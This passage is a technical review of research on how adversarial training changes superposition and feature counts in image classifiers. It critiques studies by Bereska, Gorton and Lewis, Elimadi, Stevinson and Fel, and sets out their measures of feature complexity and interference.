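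Bereska and colleagues report that adversarial training adds effective features when the task is simple relative to the network's capacity (the abundance regime) and removes them when the task is hard or the network is narrow (the scarcity regime). This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

### Were difficulty and capacity separated?

The researchers attribute whether networks gained or lost features to the ratio of task demands to capacity. The single-layer networks provide the best test of this because the researchers varied both width and the number of classes on the same dataset. In these networks, width seems to have determined the direction of the change. The narrow networks lost features regardless of the number of classes, while the widest gained features even with ten classes.

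The ratio of classes to neurons doesn't determine when F starts to rise. If it did, ten classes would need five times the width that two classes need, but both turning points lie between 32 and 128 neurons, a fourfold range. The number of classes is only a rough measure of difficulty, so some other ratio might still fit.

Changing the number of classes also changes things other than difficulty. If the two-class tasks used only images from those two classes, the network had fewer and less varied images to learn from. The same ε may be a more severe attack on a harder task, since a change too small to turn a 0 into a 1 might still turn a 4 into a 9. A narrow network that failed to learn ten classes under strong attacks would lose effective features because it had learned less.

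For ResNet-18, the average slope mostly describes the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters, and the last of the network's four stages contains about three quarters of the parameters. The average can therefore rise steeply while the early layers lose half of their effective features.

They also list several patterns they can't explain. Some MLPs had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, contrary to their hypothesis. The largest losses occurred in the first layer of MLPs but in the second layer of CNNs. The statistical evidence was also consistently weaker for MLPs (p about 0.09) than for CNNs (p below 0.02).

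### What a change in F can mean

F can rise without superposition. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 50 effective features to 100, F/N rises from about 0.1 to 0.2, and every feature could still have its own neuron. The regimes describe changes relative to each network's starting value, so they don't show whether a layer that gained features ended up with more features than neurons. In wide layers, networks may have become more robust by using spare neurons, which would be compatible with the idea that overlap between features causes vulnerability.

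F may also change when the network's features do not. With the penalty strength used here (λ = 0.1), a feature smaller than about 0.05 should disappear from the autoencoder's code, judging by the example in the section on learning several functions. If adversarial training doubled the size of all activations, a feature of size 0.04 would grow to 0.08 and be counted. Pooling the counts from ordinary and attacked images causes a similar problem, because part of the slope may reflect differences between the two kinds of image.

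Bereska and colleagues concede that F depends on the quality of the autoencoder and that their experiments don't establish how superposition and robustness are causally related.

Even an accurately measured drop in F wouldn't show that the remaining features are easier to interpret. If a two-neuron layer went from representing five features in a pentagon to three features 120° apart, F would fall from 5 to 3, but the layer would still be in superposition.

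A low F can go along with neurons that are harder to interpret and a network that performs worse. F fell in the dropout experiment described earlier, although dropout encourages polysemantic neurons. Bereska and colleagues raised the dropout rate in steps from 0 to 90% in networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, and accuracy fell along with F. At 90%, a layer of 16 neurons has fewer than two active at a time on average, while a layer of 128 has about 13, which may be why narrow networks lost more.

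Adversarially trained image networks often seem easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Where adversarial training raises F, having fewer features can't explain why they seem easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network may replace unreadable shortcuts with features closer to human concepts, or that the benefit may occur only in the scarcity regime. F doesn't measure interpretability, so testing either idea would require a separate measure.

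### Experiments that found less superposition

Earlier the same year, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reported the result the original hypothesis predicts. They trained the copying network of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. Adversarial training reduced the squared norm per unit at a given level of sparsity. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, it roughly halved the average interference.

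Gorton and Lewis also compared versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But robust networks might confine their activity to fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. The two researchers did standardize the activations first, which avoids the problem of scale described above.

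These results may fit the scarcity regime. The toy model has five features for every dimension, so it has no spare capacity, and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10. But the two teams measured superposition differently, so we don't know whether both methods would give the same result for the same network.

A smaller squared norm could mean either fewer features or shorter arrows. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted the features whose arrows had almost vanished and found more after adversarial training. In a second experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. An ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

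Elimadi interprets this as evidence that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which are useful patterns that small perturbations can destroy. But the experiment's design made this result likely. The attack was a tenth the size of the average input. At 90% sparsity that is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have. The experiment shows that a network drops features that an attack can overwhelm, but not that such features are common in images. Elimadi leaves open whether the reduction in superposition makes real networks easier to interpret.

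### Adding classes at a fixed width

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task to separate the number of classes from the content of the images. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a narrow layer. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check whether an attack had fooled the network or had changed the correct answer.

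When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes while keeping the width fixed steadily lowered accuracy under attack. This is one of the few experiments that vary only target complexity, meaning here the number of outputs per dimension. But it measures vulnerability, not how readable the features are.

They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, with a narrow layer before the output. The output weights give each class a known direction in that layer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between these directions was 0.61 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also changed the scores of unrelated classes such as horse and ship. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side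 effects well with two dimensions (correlation 0.89) but poorly with ten (0.16).

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. This is compatible with the two regimes, because superposition can expose a network to attack even if adversarial training sometimes protects it by other means, such as adding features. The results of Bereska and colleagues are evidence against the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but not against the claim that interference can make attacks succeed.

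### Scoring the complexity of individual features

All of these experiments vary the complexity of the task, whereas an earlier study by Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, scored the complexity of individual features in a much larger network. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet to 78.9% accuracy. From its last hidden layer they extracted a dictionary of 10,000 features, about five times the number of neurons. Predictions from activations reconstructed with these features matched the network's own more than 99% of the time.

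Their score measures how late in the network a feature becomes available to a linear readout. For a feature z and n layers, it is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σₗ Var(z) × R²ₗ

where R²ₗ is the share of the feature's variance that a linear readout of layer l explains. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and there are four layers. If the readouts explain 80%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the variance, K is 0.075, and the feature is simple. If they explain 0%, 0%, 20% and 100%, K is 0.7. (One passage in the paper gives the scale the other way round, but the formula and the appendix agree that a high score means a complex feature.)

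The simplest features included grass, sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people were of medium complexity, and the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. These labels come from looking at 30 of the 150 groups into which the researchers sorted the features. They suggest that complex features can have short descriptions, although looking at pictures is a weak test of whether a description is right.

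Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between K and a similar score for when a feature became decodable. This result agrees with the experiments on easy and hard features described earlier. Two researchers worked on both studies.

Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average contribution, positive or negative, to the score of the predicted class. After one epoch, importance was not clearly related to complexity, but by the end of training the most important features were mostly simple. Average complexity rose early in training and then leveled off, while the most important 1% of features became simpler, meaning that they became available in earlier layers.

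Complexity and importance could be related partly because the formulas for both depend on how much a feature varies. If readouts explain 90% of a feature's variance at every layer, its complexity K is 0.1 when the variance is 1 but 0.55 when the variance is 0.5. A feature with smaller values also contributes less to the output if its weight is the same, so it would seem both more complex and less important. This effect shrinks as the features' variances get closer to 1, and Fel and colleagues say they are typically around 1.

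When the researchers removed the most complex features step by step, the network's performance fell noticeably, despite these features' low importance. They propose that many such features support the output together, although each contributes little on its own. An analyst who kept only the most important features would miss this combined contribution.

Complex features were also more sensitive to random noise in the image. This might help explain why adversarial training removes features from networks trained on hard tasks, if those tasks rely on more complex features. But random noise has much less effect than a deliberate attack of the same size, and the features that ResNet-18 lost were in its early layers, where simple features should be most common.

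When Fel and colleagues hid a random share of the neurons, complex features lost more of their signal than simple ones. They take this to mean that the network stores complex features in fewer neurons, with less duplication. If so, complex features may not always be hard to locate.

The score assumes that each layer makes every feature as easy as possible to read linearly. If a layer prepares a feature in a nonlinear form for later use, the score overstates the feature's complexity. For example, a layer could contain both bits of an XOR perfectly while a linear readout explained none of the XOR's variance. The study also covers only one network, so it can't show how the scores change with width or the number of classes.

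*From Colors to Classes* (2025) extended these questions to vision transformers by scoring the complexity of the five images that activated each neuron most strongly. The average rose with depth in every model tested except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers and dipped before rising again at the end. A complex image can activate a neuron because of one simple patch of color, so this is a less direct measure than K.

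*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to follow features as they move between layers during training. At each stage, it counts the dictionary entries that are active on more than 0.1% of test images. Unlike F, this count weights an entry that responds to one image in 500 the same as one that responds to half of them.
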